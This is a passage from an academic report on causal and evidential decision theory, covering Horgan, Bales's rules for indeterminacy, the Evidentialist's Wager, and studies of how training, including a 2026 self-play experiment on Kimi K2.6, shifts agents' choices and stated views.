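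A causalist can stipulate a conditional that does not backtrack and use it in her formula, even though backtracking readings are often natural in ordinary English, as *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts. Horgan can reply that the stipulation makes CDT definite without showing that its conditional is the right one to act on. In a different defence, John Martin Fischer claimed that causalists could accept the backtracking counterfactuals as true and still take both boxes because two-boxing dominates. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this defence fails. On the usual view, the dominance argument works only if the forecast would have been the same whatever the agent chose.

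Horgan (2017), in *Essays on paradoxes*, reprints the 1981 paper with a later essay that calls the problem a stalemate. In that essay he gives each side an argument about what is in the chooser's power. For the report case, again with an overseer who is certainly right, they become:

- For the short report: either the agent has the power to get 100 points with the short report and 99 with the full one, or it has the power to get 0 with the short report and −1 with the full one. Either way, it can do better by writing the short report.
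- For the full report: the agent has no power to make the forecast wrong, but it can write either report. It therefore has the power to get 99 points with the full report and 0 with the short one.

The argument for the short report holds fixed what the overseer forecast, while the argument for the full report holds fixed that the forecast was right. The two arguments rely on different ideas of what is in the agent's power, and defenders of either idea can reject the other only by assuming their own.

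To make the one-boxer's idea more vivid, Horgan imagines a hungry prisoner who is due to die tomorrow. One box contains a delicious meal. The other contains a note that will free him, but only if an infallible predictor expected him to leave the meal. Horgan suspects that most two-boxers would leave it. His guess may be right, but it is about what frightened people would do, and a causalist can say that fear makes people irrational.

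In his most recent essay on the problem, Horgan traces the conflict to practical rationality itself. According to the publisher's summary of his book, the ordinary concept of practical rationality contains standards that can directly conflict. Horgan would still take one box, because he would rather regret leaving $1,000 behind than regret being someone the predictor expected to take both boxes, but he does not claim that this makes two-boxing irrational. On this later view, the agent violates a genuine standard whatever it does, whereas if "rational" were vague, there would be no fact that the agent had violated anything.

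### Vagueness in "rational"

Bales proposes that CDT and EDT each play a partial role in the true account of rational choice. "Rationally permissible" is then vague, as "red" is for a borderline swatch of paint, and each theory is one way of making it precise. Of the two reports in the report case, EDT permits only the full one and CDT permits only the short one, so each report is indeterminately permissible.

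One way to support this view starts from how words get their meanings:

1. What "rational" means depends on how people use it and on which principles they treat as central to it.
2. Two principles seem central: do what you expect to bring about good results, and do what gives you the best evidence of good results.
3. The principles agree in nearly every decision that people face, so ordinary usage gives little reason to favour either.
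4. In Newcomb's problem they disagree, and informed people remain divided without seeming to misunderstand the word.
5. If nothing else favours one principle, there is no fact about which of them "rational" expresses.

The argument is weakest where it infers indeterminacy from disagreement, because experts often disagree about questions that have definite answers. Spencer, for instance, believes that it is always determinate which options are permissible and is convinced that Newcomb's problem requires two-boxing. He regards work by Briggs as the most sustained argument against determinacy. Briggs argued that an adequate decision theory must satisfy two principles and proved that no theory can satisfy both, but Spencer rejects both principles.

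A defender of indeterminacy can reply that this disagreement is unusual. Mathematicians who disagree about a conjecture usually agree that a proof would settle it, but one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about the payoffs, the probabilities, the causes and even who ends up richer, and still disagree about what to do. This makes indeterminacy more plausible, although the conflict between standards that Horgan describes would explain the same facts.

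There is also a practical objection. If the verdict were indeterminate only because "rational" is vague, we could replace the word with two precise terms, such as "causally rational" and "evidentially rational". The agent could then say which report was rational in each sense, but it would still have to choose which one to write.

### Different quantities on different occasions

Spencer argues against rational monism, the view that one quantity always determines which options are permissible. EDT and CDT are both monist, since each uses its own version of expected utility for every decision. He thinks Newcomb's problem refutes EDT as a universal standard, and he uses a predictor called the Frustrater to argue against CDT.

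The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted box A, it put $100 in box B, and if it predicted box B, it put $100 in box A. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so under CDT at least one of them is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore implies that the agent should never take the envelope. But whichever box the agent takes is probably empty, and Spencer thinks it should clearly take the envelope.

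This does not rule out some other universal quantity, so he adds another case. The agent points to one of two boxes and gets what is inside. One box contains $100 and the other nothing, and a predictor has tried to put the money in the box the agent will not choose. Pointing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90 per cent accurate about right-handed choices and only 50 per cent accurate about left-handed ones. A right-handed choice therefore has an evidential value of $15 and a left-handed one $50. Spencer thinks the agent should use its left hand, even though pointing to the same box with the right hand would earn $5 more, wherever the money is.

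Suppose instead that the agent can point only to the white box. In every state, using the right hand then pays $5 more than the only alternative, and Spencer thinks it is required, just as two-boxing is. Removing options has reversed the order of the two that remain. Most familiar quantities, such as height, cannot produce such a reversal, since the taller of two people is still taller after others leave the room. If Spencer's intuitions are right, any theory that scores each option independently of the alternatives is wrong, including CDT and EDT. Other theories use more complicated scores that depend on the alternatives, but he doubts that anyone can explain why such scores should matter.

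Spencer's own explanation starts from a case without predictors. A middle box contains $9. One of the two outer boxes contains $10 and the other is empty, but the agent does not know which. The $10 box is the best choice, but the agent cannot use that fact as a guide. It should take the middle box, because each outer box is worth only $5 on average. Spencer generalises this into the rule that the agent should use the best quantity that can guide it.

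A quantity can guide the agent only if some option has the highest value both before the agent decides and supposing the agent chooses that option. CDT passes this test in the report case, because the short report is one point better whatever probability the agent gives to the budget. It fails in the Frustrater case, because choosing box A would be evidence that the money was in box B, and choosing box B would be evidence that it was in box A.

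When CDT fails the test, Spencer's agent makes its dependency hypotheses less detailed. These hypotheses normally specify the laws of nature and the whole of history up to the choice. The agent removes the most recent stretch of history, then a slightly longer one, and so on until some option passes. If it removed all of history and the laws as well, it would be using EDT. With the Frustrater, it can stop once the hypotheses no longer specify the prediction. Each box is then worth almost nothing, and the envelope is worth $40.

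Spencer considers a simpler rule, to use EDT whenever CDT fails, but he thinks it gives the wrong answer in a complicated variant of the pointing case. In this variant, two minions make the predictions. One is 90 per cent accurate about both hands and the other 50 per cent. An earlier predictor assigned the more accurate minion to agents it expected to use their right hands. EDT recommends the left hand, because using it is evidence that the agent faces the less accurate minion. Spencer objects that the agent would be giving up $5 only for good news. His own theory recommends the right hand, because it uses hypotheses that specify the minion but not the minion's prediction. He admits that his theory would recommend the left hand if the minions had made their predictions first, and he is unsure whether that is a mistake.

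A more serious difficulty is how he ranks quantities from best to worst. He scores a quantity by the results the agent can expect from maximising it, averaged over all possible decision problems, but he does not know how to weight the problems. In a simulation of 15,000 random problems, CDT scored highest. With its score set at 1, three intermediate quantities scored 0.9778, 0.9685 and 0.9651, and EDT scored 0.9642. But for quantities that depend only on the agent's beliefs and values, the scoring method uses CDT's own expected utilities, so none of them could have beaten CDT, and an evidentialist has no reason to accept the method.

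Spencer replies that a good method should never score any quantity above choosing the option that is actually best. He has found no plausible method that meets this condition and also ranks EDT above CDT. Until someone finds one, evidentialists can object to his scores but have no alternative to offer. In the report case, his theory requires the short report.

### Indeterminacy and uncertainty

An agent that thinks the verdict is indeterminate differs from one that does not know which theory is true. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), J. Robert G. Williams makes the same distinction for the outcomes of acts. Under uncertainty, the agent does not know which outcome an act will lead to, while under indeterminacy there is no fact about which outcome it will lead to.

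In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe someone who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a life-saving cure. For $5 she can buy a book from the year 10,000 that identifies the correct decision theory and convinces everyone who reads it. If she is uncertain which theory is correct, it seems reckless not to buy the book. But if Bales is right, no book could identify one correct theory. She would learn from an accurate book that the answer is indeterminate, and she would face the same choice with $5 less.

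An agent can also be unsure both whether the question has an answer and what the answer is if there is one. In that case the book might be worth buying, since the buyer could at least learn from it that there was no point in looking further.

### Five rules for choosing

An earlier paper, *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017), considers how an agent should act when no option is determinately permissible. Bales does not discuss CDT or EDT in it, but his rules apply to any two sharpenings. An option is choiceworthy if the agent may reasonably choose it. One option indeterminacy-dominates another if it is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

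- **Conservative:** determinately permissible options are choiceworthy and determinately impermissible ones are not. For an indeterminately permissible option, there is no fact about whether it is choiceworthy.
- **Liberal:** if any options are determinately permissible, only those are choiceworthy. Otherwise, all the indeterminately permissible options are.
- **Modest:** determinately permissible options are choiceworthy and determinately impermissible ones are not. An indeterminately permissible option is choiceworthy unless another option indeterminacy-dominates it.
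- **Ordinal Hedging:** an option is choiceworthy if no other option indeterminacy-dominates it.
- **Cardinal Hedging:** an option is choiceworthy if the sum of its values on all the sharpenings is at least as high as any other option's.

Bales finds Conservative implicit in work by Susanna Rinard and attributes Liberal to Williams. He thinks a single example refutes both. Alice enters a cabinet, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, After-Alice, is still Alice. Alice has three options. "Wealth" gives After-Alice $20,000, "Pittance" gives After-Alice $1, and "Generous" gives Alice's brother Bob $100,000 while After-Alice watches. Alice hates Bob and would rather he stayed poor, but if she has to watch him get money, she values it as much as her own. She does not care about anyone else's money.

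If After-Alice is Alice, Generous is best, then Wealth, then Pittance. If After-Alice is somebody else, Wealth and Pittance are equally good and Generous is worst. Pittance is tied for best on one sharpening but not the other, so it is indeterminately permissible. Liberal allows Alice to choose it, while on Conservative there is no fact about whether she may. But choosing Pittance ($1) over Wealth ($20,000) would be absurd, since Wealth is better on one sharpening and no worse on the other. A defender of Conservative could reply that Pittance only seems less reasonable to us, and that there is no further fact about whether to choose it. Bales leaves the reader to judge this reply.

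The remaining rules disagree about compromises. Suppose two sharpenings rank three options in opposite orders, so that the same option comes second on both. Modest forbids choosing that option, while Ordinal Hedging allows it. The option is impermissible on both sharpenings, so it is determinately impermissible, and it may seem to follow from the meaning of the word that nobody should choose it. But choosing it avoids the worst option on either sharpening. Taking the $9 box is reasonable even though the agent knows that another box contains more, and hedging between sharpenings may be reasonable for a similar reason.

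Ordinal Hedging can allow very poor compromises, because it ignores how much better or worse the options are. Bertha, who is entirely selfish, will enter the same cabinet in a week. She can have $100 now, have $1,000 paid to After-Bertha next week, or have $50.01 paid on each occasion. Compared with taking $100 now, the split leaves her two cents better off if After-Bertha is Bertha, and $49.99 worse off if After-Bertha is somebody else. The split comes second on both sharpenings, so Ordinal Hedging allows it, even though the possible gain is hardly worth the possible loss. Under Cardinal Hedging, the totals across the two sharpenings are $200 for the money now, $150.03 for the split and $1,000 for the later payment, so Bertha should wait.

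Bales tentatively concludes that people who reject compromises should accept Modest and those who allow them should accept Cardinal Hedging. He is more confident that an indeterminacy-dominated option is never choiceworthy.

### The rules in the report case

In the basic case with an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time, each of the two reports is best under one of the two theories. Liberal, Modest and Ordinal Hedging therefore allow the agent to write either. Cardinal Hedging also compares the margins. The full report is better by 79 points under EDT and worse by 1 under CDT, so Cardinal Hedging favours it by 78 points.

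For an accuracy of r, the margin under EDT is 200r − 101, and the total margin is:

(200r − 101) − 1 = 200r − 102

The full report therefore wins when r is above 0.51.

Suppose the agent can also write a partial report, which loses it half a point for effort, and that agents that write partial reports have the budget half the time. Under EDT, the partial report is worth 49.5 points, between 89 for the full report and 10 for the short one. Under CDT, it is half a point worse than the short report and half a point better than the full one. Both theories rank it second, so Modest forbids it and Ordinal Hedging allows it.

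The counterexample to Conservative and Liberal has an equivalent here. Suppose the agent can write the short report as a paragraph or as a list, and both take the same effort. Agents that write paragraphs have the budget 10 per cent of the time, and agents that write lists have it 5 per cent of the time. Under CDT the two formats are equally good, but under EDT the list is worth 5 points less. Liberal allows the agent to choose the list, even though it has no reason to choose it over the paragraph.

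| Rule | Full or short | With a partial report added | With a short list added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | No fact about either | Not partial; no fact about the others | No fact about any |
| Liberal | Either | Full or short | Any of the three |
| Modest | Either | Full or short | Full or paragraph |
| Ordinal Hedging | Either | Any of the three | Full or paragraph |
| Cardinal Hedging | Full | Full | Full |

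Cardinal Hedging sometimes chooses a compromise. Suppose the partial report lost the agent only a fifth of a point, and agents who wrote it had the budget 89 per cent of the time. It would then be worth 88.8 points under EDT, just below the full report. It would beat the short report by 78.8 points under EDT and lose to it by 0.2 under CDT, for a total margin of 78.6, slightly more than the full report's 78. An agent using Cardinal Hedging would therefore write the partial report, although neither theory ranks it first.

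The full report is choiceworthy under both rules that Bales thinks survive, while the short one is choiceworthy only under Modest. An agent that cannot decide between the rules therefore has some reason to write the full report when the overseer is this accurate.

The rules also apply to indeterminacy within CDT, as in the earlier case where the facts determined only that the chance of an audit was between 0.01 and 0.05. Modest allows either report in that case. Cardinal Hedging, with equal weight across that range, favours the full report.

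An agent that is free to choose either option in each decision can do badly over a series of them. Suppose it gives up 20 points to avoid seeing its balance, as EDT recommends, and then writes the short report, as CDT recommends. Each choice was indeterminately permissible, but on both sharpenings the combination is worse than looking for free and writing the same report. Under EDT the agent can expect −10 points instead of 10, and under CDT it has also wasted the 20 points.

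Williams recognises that an agent needs to coordinate its choices over time, and compares two ways of doing so. The agent can remain undecided but keep track of its earlier choices so that later ones do not conflict with them, or it can settle on one view when it has to act, even though the choice of view is arbitrary. Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to Williams's theory and defends alternatives on which what an agent should do depends on its state at the time. Moss compares an agent torn between two interpretations of a decision with one torn between values that have no common measure. If CDT and EDT are like such values, the sums in Cardinal Hedging may make no sense.

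### Whether the points can be added

Bales does not say how to measure an option's value on a sharpening. He leaves defenders of Cardinal Hedging to explain how those values relate to the values of outcomes and to the utilities of ordinary decision theory. The rule also works only if a point under EDT counts as much as a point under CDT.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that expected values can be compared between EDT and CDT. A decision theory tells an agent how to act on its values, but not what to value. If the agent in the report case values the budget at 100 and its effort at 1, it does so whichever theory it follows. EDT and CDT calculate expected value with different probabilities, but they can use the same values for the outcomes. Moral theories are harder to compare, because they often disagree about what has value and share no unit of measurement.

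Some decision theorists derive an agent's values from its preferences. This makes it difficult to put causal and evidential decision theory on a common scale, because an agent cannot have the preferences of a causalist and an evidentialist at once. MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem by Joyce that covers both theories. Evidential and causal supposition agree when the agent supposes something trivially true, and this agreement can fix the common scale.

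They also consider the objection that a common scale favours EDT, just as a similar method of comparing moral theories would give total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's welfare, far more influence than average utilitarianism in any large population. They answer that EDT does not always have more at stake. Suppose your choice in a version of Newcomb's problem determines how much money goes to charity, and your evil twin, who always chooses as you do, gives half as much to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The difference between your options is $10,000 under CDT and only $4,800 under EDT.

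This argument is fairly convincing about the unit of measurement, but it does not settle how much weight each sharpening should have. Cardinal Hedging in its basic form weights them equally. Bales allows for unequal weights, since one sharpening may fit the ordinary meaning of a word better than another. If EDT has weight w and CDT has weight 1 − w, the full report is better when:

w(200r − 101) > 1 − w

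If r is 0.9, this requires w to be above 1/80, or 1.25 per cent. If w is 10 per cent, the overseer's accuracy must be above 0.55. If w is 1 per cent, the result is only a tie even if the overseer is perfectly accurate.

These weights cannot be probabilities that a theory is true, because on Bales's view neither theory is uniquely correct. In 1993 Nozick suggested that CDT and EDT both have normative force and that the weights should measure how much each has, but nobody knows how to measure this. Counting sharpenings does not help, because the result depends on how finely one divides them. If the three formulas for CDT counted as three sharpenings, the full report's lead in the basic case would fall from 78 points to 76. A tie would require 79 causal sharpenings for every evidential one.

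A causalist may also object that the 79 points do not measure anything the agent would lose by writing the short report. But that describes the decision according to the causal sharpening, so the objection assumes that this sharpening should decide the matter. An evidentialist who ignored the one point of effort would make the same mistake.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues reach a similar result from uncertainty. In their main example, a visible box contains one dose of a cure and an opaque box contains ten doses if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box. With a predictor who is 99 per cent reliable, one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, and two-boxing by one life under CDT. They argue that an altruistic person should usually take one box even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. The argument has these premises:

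1. CDT is not certain, so she should give some credence to EDT.
2. When theories disagree, she should hedge, giving more weight to a theory if more is at stake under it.
3. EDT and CDT use the same values, so she can compare their stakes.
4. She cares about good results for everyone, including results that other people bring about.
5. Many other agents face similar choices and tend to choose as she does.

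Under EDT, her one-boxing is evidence that those other agents will also take one box and save more lives. Since she cares about these lives, the stakes under EDT grow with the number of similar agents. Her choice does not cause theirs, so the stakes under CDT stay the same.

Suppose she gives EDT a credence of only 1 per cent. If we count only her own choice, one-boxing has a weighted gain of 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088 lives, and a weighted loss of 0.99 lives. The gain exceeds the loss only if the existence of similar agents multiplies EDT's stakes by more than 11.25. If her choice raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point, about 1,025 such agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider this number modest, because estimates of how many people might ever live go as high as 10 million billion for Earth alone.

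In the report case, the agent's own stakes under EDT are already 79 times those under CDT. If it maximises expected value across the theories, it should write the full report when its credence in EDT is above 1.25 per cent, even if it cares only about its own points. This is the same calculation as Cardinal Hedging with unequal weights, except that the weights now represent how likely each theory is to be true. At a credence of 1 per cent, it should write the short report. If it also cared about the points of one exact copy facing the same choice with its own overseer, the stakes under EDT would double, and the full report would be better even at 1 per cent. Copies would not raise the stakes for a selfish agent.

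The evidence for hedging comes mostly from cases where people's intuitions follow the stakes. If the opaque box may contain a million doses of the cure and the visible box contains only a stick of gum, taking only the opaque box seems right. If the visible box also contains a million doses, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a million doses and the gum, taking both seems right, although EDT still recommends one box and CDT both. MacAskill and colleagues report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. This sensitivity to stakes explains the appeal of Horgan's prisoner case, in which a causalist risks only a meal. But the evidence concerns what people find reasonable, and a causalist can dismiss it as she dismisses other intuitions about one-boxing.

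The premise about other agents is also uncertain. Some agents might tend to take two boxes when she takes one. If they outnumbered the agents that choose as she does, even EDT would recommend two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues think this unlikely unless she has reason to think she is unusual. If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many similar agents, and she would need a way to compare infinite amounts of good. MacAskill and colleagues' argument works on one leading proposal, but that proposal sometimes conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

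Hedging also leads to a regress, which they leave unsolved. Someone who is uncertain whether CDT or EDT is true should probably also be uncertain how to act on that uncertainty. One alternative to hedging is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, which means taking both boxes if she favours CDT. She then needs a further rule to choose between hedging and this alternative, and so on. Vagueness may create the same difficulty. If it is indeterminate whether Modest or Cardinal Hedging is correct, the agent needs another rule to choose between them, and there may be no fact about which rule is the right one.

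## Whether training can give an agent a decision theory

Training shapes how an agent chooses, whether or not anyone has settled which decision theory is correct. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent tries out acts, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the acts that scored well. The procedure does not refer to CDT or EDT, but its rewards may favour the choices that one theory recommends, and a model that learns those choices may also start to endorse the theory.

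### Scoring the report or the result

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants only a high score from an overseer, who bases the score on how good the outcome seems. In this report, "overseer" already means whoever predicts the agent's choices, so "grader" will mean whoever awards the score.

The agent uses a decision theory to choose the report with the best expected score. The grader also uses one, which may be different, to estimate how good the outcome is, given what it can see. Oesterheld proves that what the grader can see determines which of the two theories governs the agent's behaviour.

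Suppose forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time, and the grader sees the agent's final points and awards exactly that score. The grader's theory makes no difference, because the grader has nothing left to estimate. The agent is in the basic report case, so it writes the full report if it follows EDT and the short one if it follows CDT.

Now suppose the grader sees only the report and never learns whether the agent had the budget. A grader that follows EDT awards 89 for a full report and 10 for a short one. A grader that follows CDT, and considers the agent equally likely to have had the budget or not, awards 49 for a full report and 50 for a short one. The report now causes the score, because the grader reads it before scoring. An agent that knows how the grader scores will therefore write whichever report scores higher, regardless of which theory the agent follows.

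| What the grader sees | Agent's theory | Grader's theory | Report the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final points | EDT | Either | Full |
| Final points | CDT | Either | Short |
| Report only | Either | EDT | Full |
| Report only | Either | CDT | Short |

The proof is short. Let U be the value of the outcome, R the score, a the report, and O what the grader observes. If agent and grader both follow EDT, the agent values a report at:

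E[R | a] = E[ E[U | a, O] | a ] = E[U | a]

The inner expectation is the grader's estimate, and the outer one is the agent's expectation of that estimate. They reduce to a single expectation because the agent cannot expect new information to shift the estimate in any particular direction. A causal grader would replace the inner a with do(a), an intervention that sets the report. But if O already reveals the points, neither a nor do(a) changes the estimate, so only the agent's outer expectation matters.

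When a causal grader sees only the report, and the report is a full one, it agrees with the evidential grader that the budget was probably in place, so it also estimates the agent's points at 89. But awarding 89 gives the agent a reason to write full reports. To make the agent follow CDT, the grader has to award 49, which is below its own estimate.

Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the grader's decision theory to govern the agent must have the grader award scores before it learns the outcome. This makes the scores less accurate, which may slow learning. If the grader sees both the act and part of the outcome, developers need to make sure that the grader's theory and the agent's are both ones they want.

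The result covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation and follows CDT or EDT. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes existing learning systems. When the grader sees outcomes, the agent's behaviour depends on which theory it follows.

### Which policies a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues answer part of this question for value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. The standard theory of these learners assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the act. Bell and colleagues define Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and later situations can also depend directly on the agent's policy.

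One example is the earlier version of the report case in which the overseer grants the budget with probability q, the agent's own probability of writing a full report. Suppose a learner starts with q at 0.5. Its full reports earn 49 points on average and its short ones 50, so it writes short reports more often. When q has fallen to 0.1, the averages are 9 and 10, so short reports still earn more. The learner ends up writing only short reports and earning nothing, although it would have earned 99 points by always writing full ones. It can't discover this from its two estimates, because they compare the two kinds of report at the current q, not the results of different values of q.

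Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every act it ever selects is among the best available, given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that the learner eventually takes the act with the highest estimate almost every time. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

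The theorem also depends on how much the learner experiments. If the learner stops trying some acts, the theorem requires only that the acts it still takes be equally good. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this weaker condition, so a learner that starts with full reports and never tries a short one could keep its 99 points.

A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy make only small changes to the results, but a learner may be unable to reach it. When Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the act it rates highest, except for occasional experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy never settles.

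Other learners choose each act with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, such a learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which this kind of learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close. So value-based learning doesn't always produce a stable policy, let alone one that follows a particular theory.

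Whether the learner behaves like CDT in Newcomb's problem also depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and that these versions fit the standard theory of learning. Suppose the overseer forecasts each report with 90 per cent accuracy, including those the learner writes as experiments. Full reports then earn 89 points on average and short ones 10, which are EDT's expected utilities, so the learner comes to write full reports, as EDT recommends. The same algorithm behaves like CDT if the overseer knows only the agent's general tendency.

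Developers could also build agents that evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and up to $10 in the opaque one. Their agent compares the expected rewards of different probabilities of one-boxing. It always takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and always takes both if the accuracy is below 0.55. EDT has the same threshold for these amounts.

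An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each option by its worst result across a range of models of the world. In this test, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not need the worst-case rule and had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues argue that the agent has a better reason for taking one box than an EDT agent does, but this problem cannot show that because EDT recommends the same choice. Their result shows that it is possible to design an agent that takes one box, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce one.

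### Training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself

Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a system's outputs without estimating the value of each act. Developers often train language models this way. In 2026, researchers used such a method on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, to test whether playing against copies of itself would make it more sympathetic to CDT.

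They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single twin prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of itself given the same prompt. In one, two market stallholders choose whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, the model writes a haiku, and whether it cooperates depends on whether the haiku mentions a river. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. Each player received 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. In half the prompts, a lone defector received 10 instead of 2.

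At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 answers in its group. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when the training had converged. By then, Kimi had produced 35,840 answers.

This scoring favours defection however many copies cooperate. Suppose k of the n answers in a group cooperate, and a lone defector receives 2:

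- A defector receives 2 from each of the k cooperators and nothing from other defectors, for a total of 2k.
- A cooperator receives 1 from each of the k − 1 other cooperators and loses 1 to each of the n − k defectors, for a total of 2k − n − 1.

In a group of n answers, a defector's total score is n + 1 higher than a cooperator's. Each answer plays n − 1 others, so the defector's average score is higher by (n + 1)/(n − 1), which is about 1.13 in a group of 16. But the average for the whole group is k/n, where k is the number of cooperators, so it falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation disappears.

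| Cooperators out of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Kimi is in the same position as the learner that drifts towards short reports. It receives more by defecting at every stage, but everyone receives less as it defects more often. When a lone defector receives 10, the gap between defectors and cooperators is even wider.

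The copies in this experiment share their weights and their prompt, but the system samples each answer separately, so one copy can defect while another cooperates. They are therefore not exact copies in the earlier sense. If all 16 had to give the same answer, they would all get the same score and training would change nothing. A group that is unanimous by chance also has no effect on training. A model that cooperated with probability 0.99 would produce no defector in about 85 per cent of groups, and one that always cooperated would never learn to defect.

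At the first step of training and again halfway through, Kimi's written reasoning on the market-stall prompt was that an identical model would choose the same price, so Kimi should hold its own. By the last step, the reasoning still included the fact that the other player was a copy, but the conclusion was that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did.

### Whether the training changed Kimi's stated views

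The researchers then asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When it did not favour CDT, it mostly named FDT or a related theory, and rarely EDT.

They also used DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Some of its questions have correct answers and test whether a model understands Newcomb-like problems. Another 130 test the model's attitudes, and each answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Oesterheld and the others had wondered whether training in such settings would make language models follow CDT more generally.

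After training, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in favour of CDT would occur about five times in a million. The net change was about 32 per cent of the answers that had originally agreed only with EDT. One more answer changed from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing with CDT.

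The change extended beyond the game Kimi had practised. Of the 24 answers, only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved predictors, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about stag hunts (games in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates too), and 3 were abstract. Kimi still correctly answered just under 90 per cent of the questions that have a correct answer, so confusion about what the theories recommend probably didn't cause the shift.

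Even so, the trained model's new views were inconsistent. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, while the untrained model never did. But when asked whether the forum LessWrong, whose users mostly reject CDT, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, neither version ever answered yes. The trained model's reasoning led it to agree that cooperation is rational.

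In another question, the model is told that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing among LessWrong users in a 2013 survey, and is asked which theory it agrees with more. Kimi chose CDT 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 25.4 per cent afterwards, but it still usually chose EDT.

### How far the result extends

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting and a scoring method that would make the effect easy to observe. For example, they scored each answer against its whole group because random pairs would have added noise. With random pairs, if two cooperators met each other and two defectors did the same, training on that group of four would reinforce cooperation.

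They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. General multi-agent training might involve far more practice, but the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and less consistent. They have no good estimate of the effect in real training, and think developers might be able to override it easily by training for the attitudes they want.

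Defecting in this game isn't clear evidence of CDT either. Because the copies answer separately, EDT's recommendation again depends on how uncertain the model is about its own tendencies. If it has no uncertainty about its probability of cooperating, EDT recommends defecting. If it instead considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that its copy cooperates is two thirds if it cooperates and one third if it defects. With the standard payoffs, the expected payoff is then 2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓ for cooperating and 2 × ⅓ = ⅔ for defecting, so EDT still recommends defecting. EDT recommends cooperating only if the two probabilities differ by more than one half.

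The prompts that give a lone defector 10 points complicate the interpretation further. If every copy cooperates with probability x, each can expect 9x − 8x² points. This peaks at about 2.5, when x is 9/16, compared with 1 if every copy always cooperates. An agent that chose the best policy for all its copies would therefore defect nearly half the time. CDT is still the simplest explanation of a model that defects on all 32 prompts, but the evidence that its view of decision theory had changed comes from the survey questions, because its behaviour alone could not show this.

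The researchers also suggest, but have not tested, ways to prevent the effect. One is to have the model follow the policy it would want every copy to follow. With the standard payoffs, the model would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if a lone defector received 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75 per cent of the time. The researchers expect that if the model could not randomise reliably, training would reinforce its defections until it always defected. They suggest giving it a tool that generates random numbers.

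Another option is to tell the model to reason causally during training, hoping it will stop when the instruction is removed. The researchers warn that this could backfire, because the instruction would produce more defections for training to reinforce.

### What models say and what they do

A model can name a decision theory without following it. The main studies measure different things:

| Study | What it examined | What it measured |
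|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | Simple value-based learners | Choices |
| Aryal and colleagues | An agent designed to compare policies | Choices |
| Training on twin prisoner's dilemmas | Kimi K2.6 | Choices during training, then stated views |
| DTBench | Language models | Understanding and stated views |
| Similarity experiments, described below | Nine language models | Choices and stated reasons |

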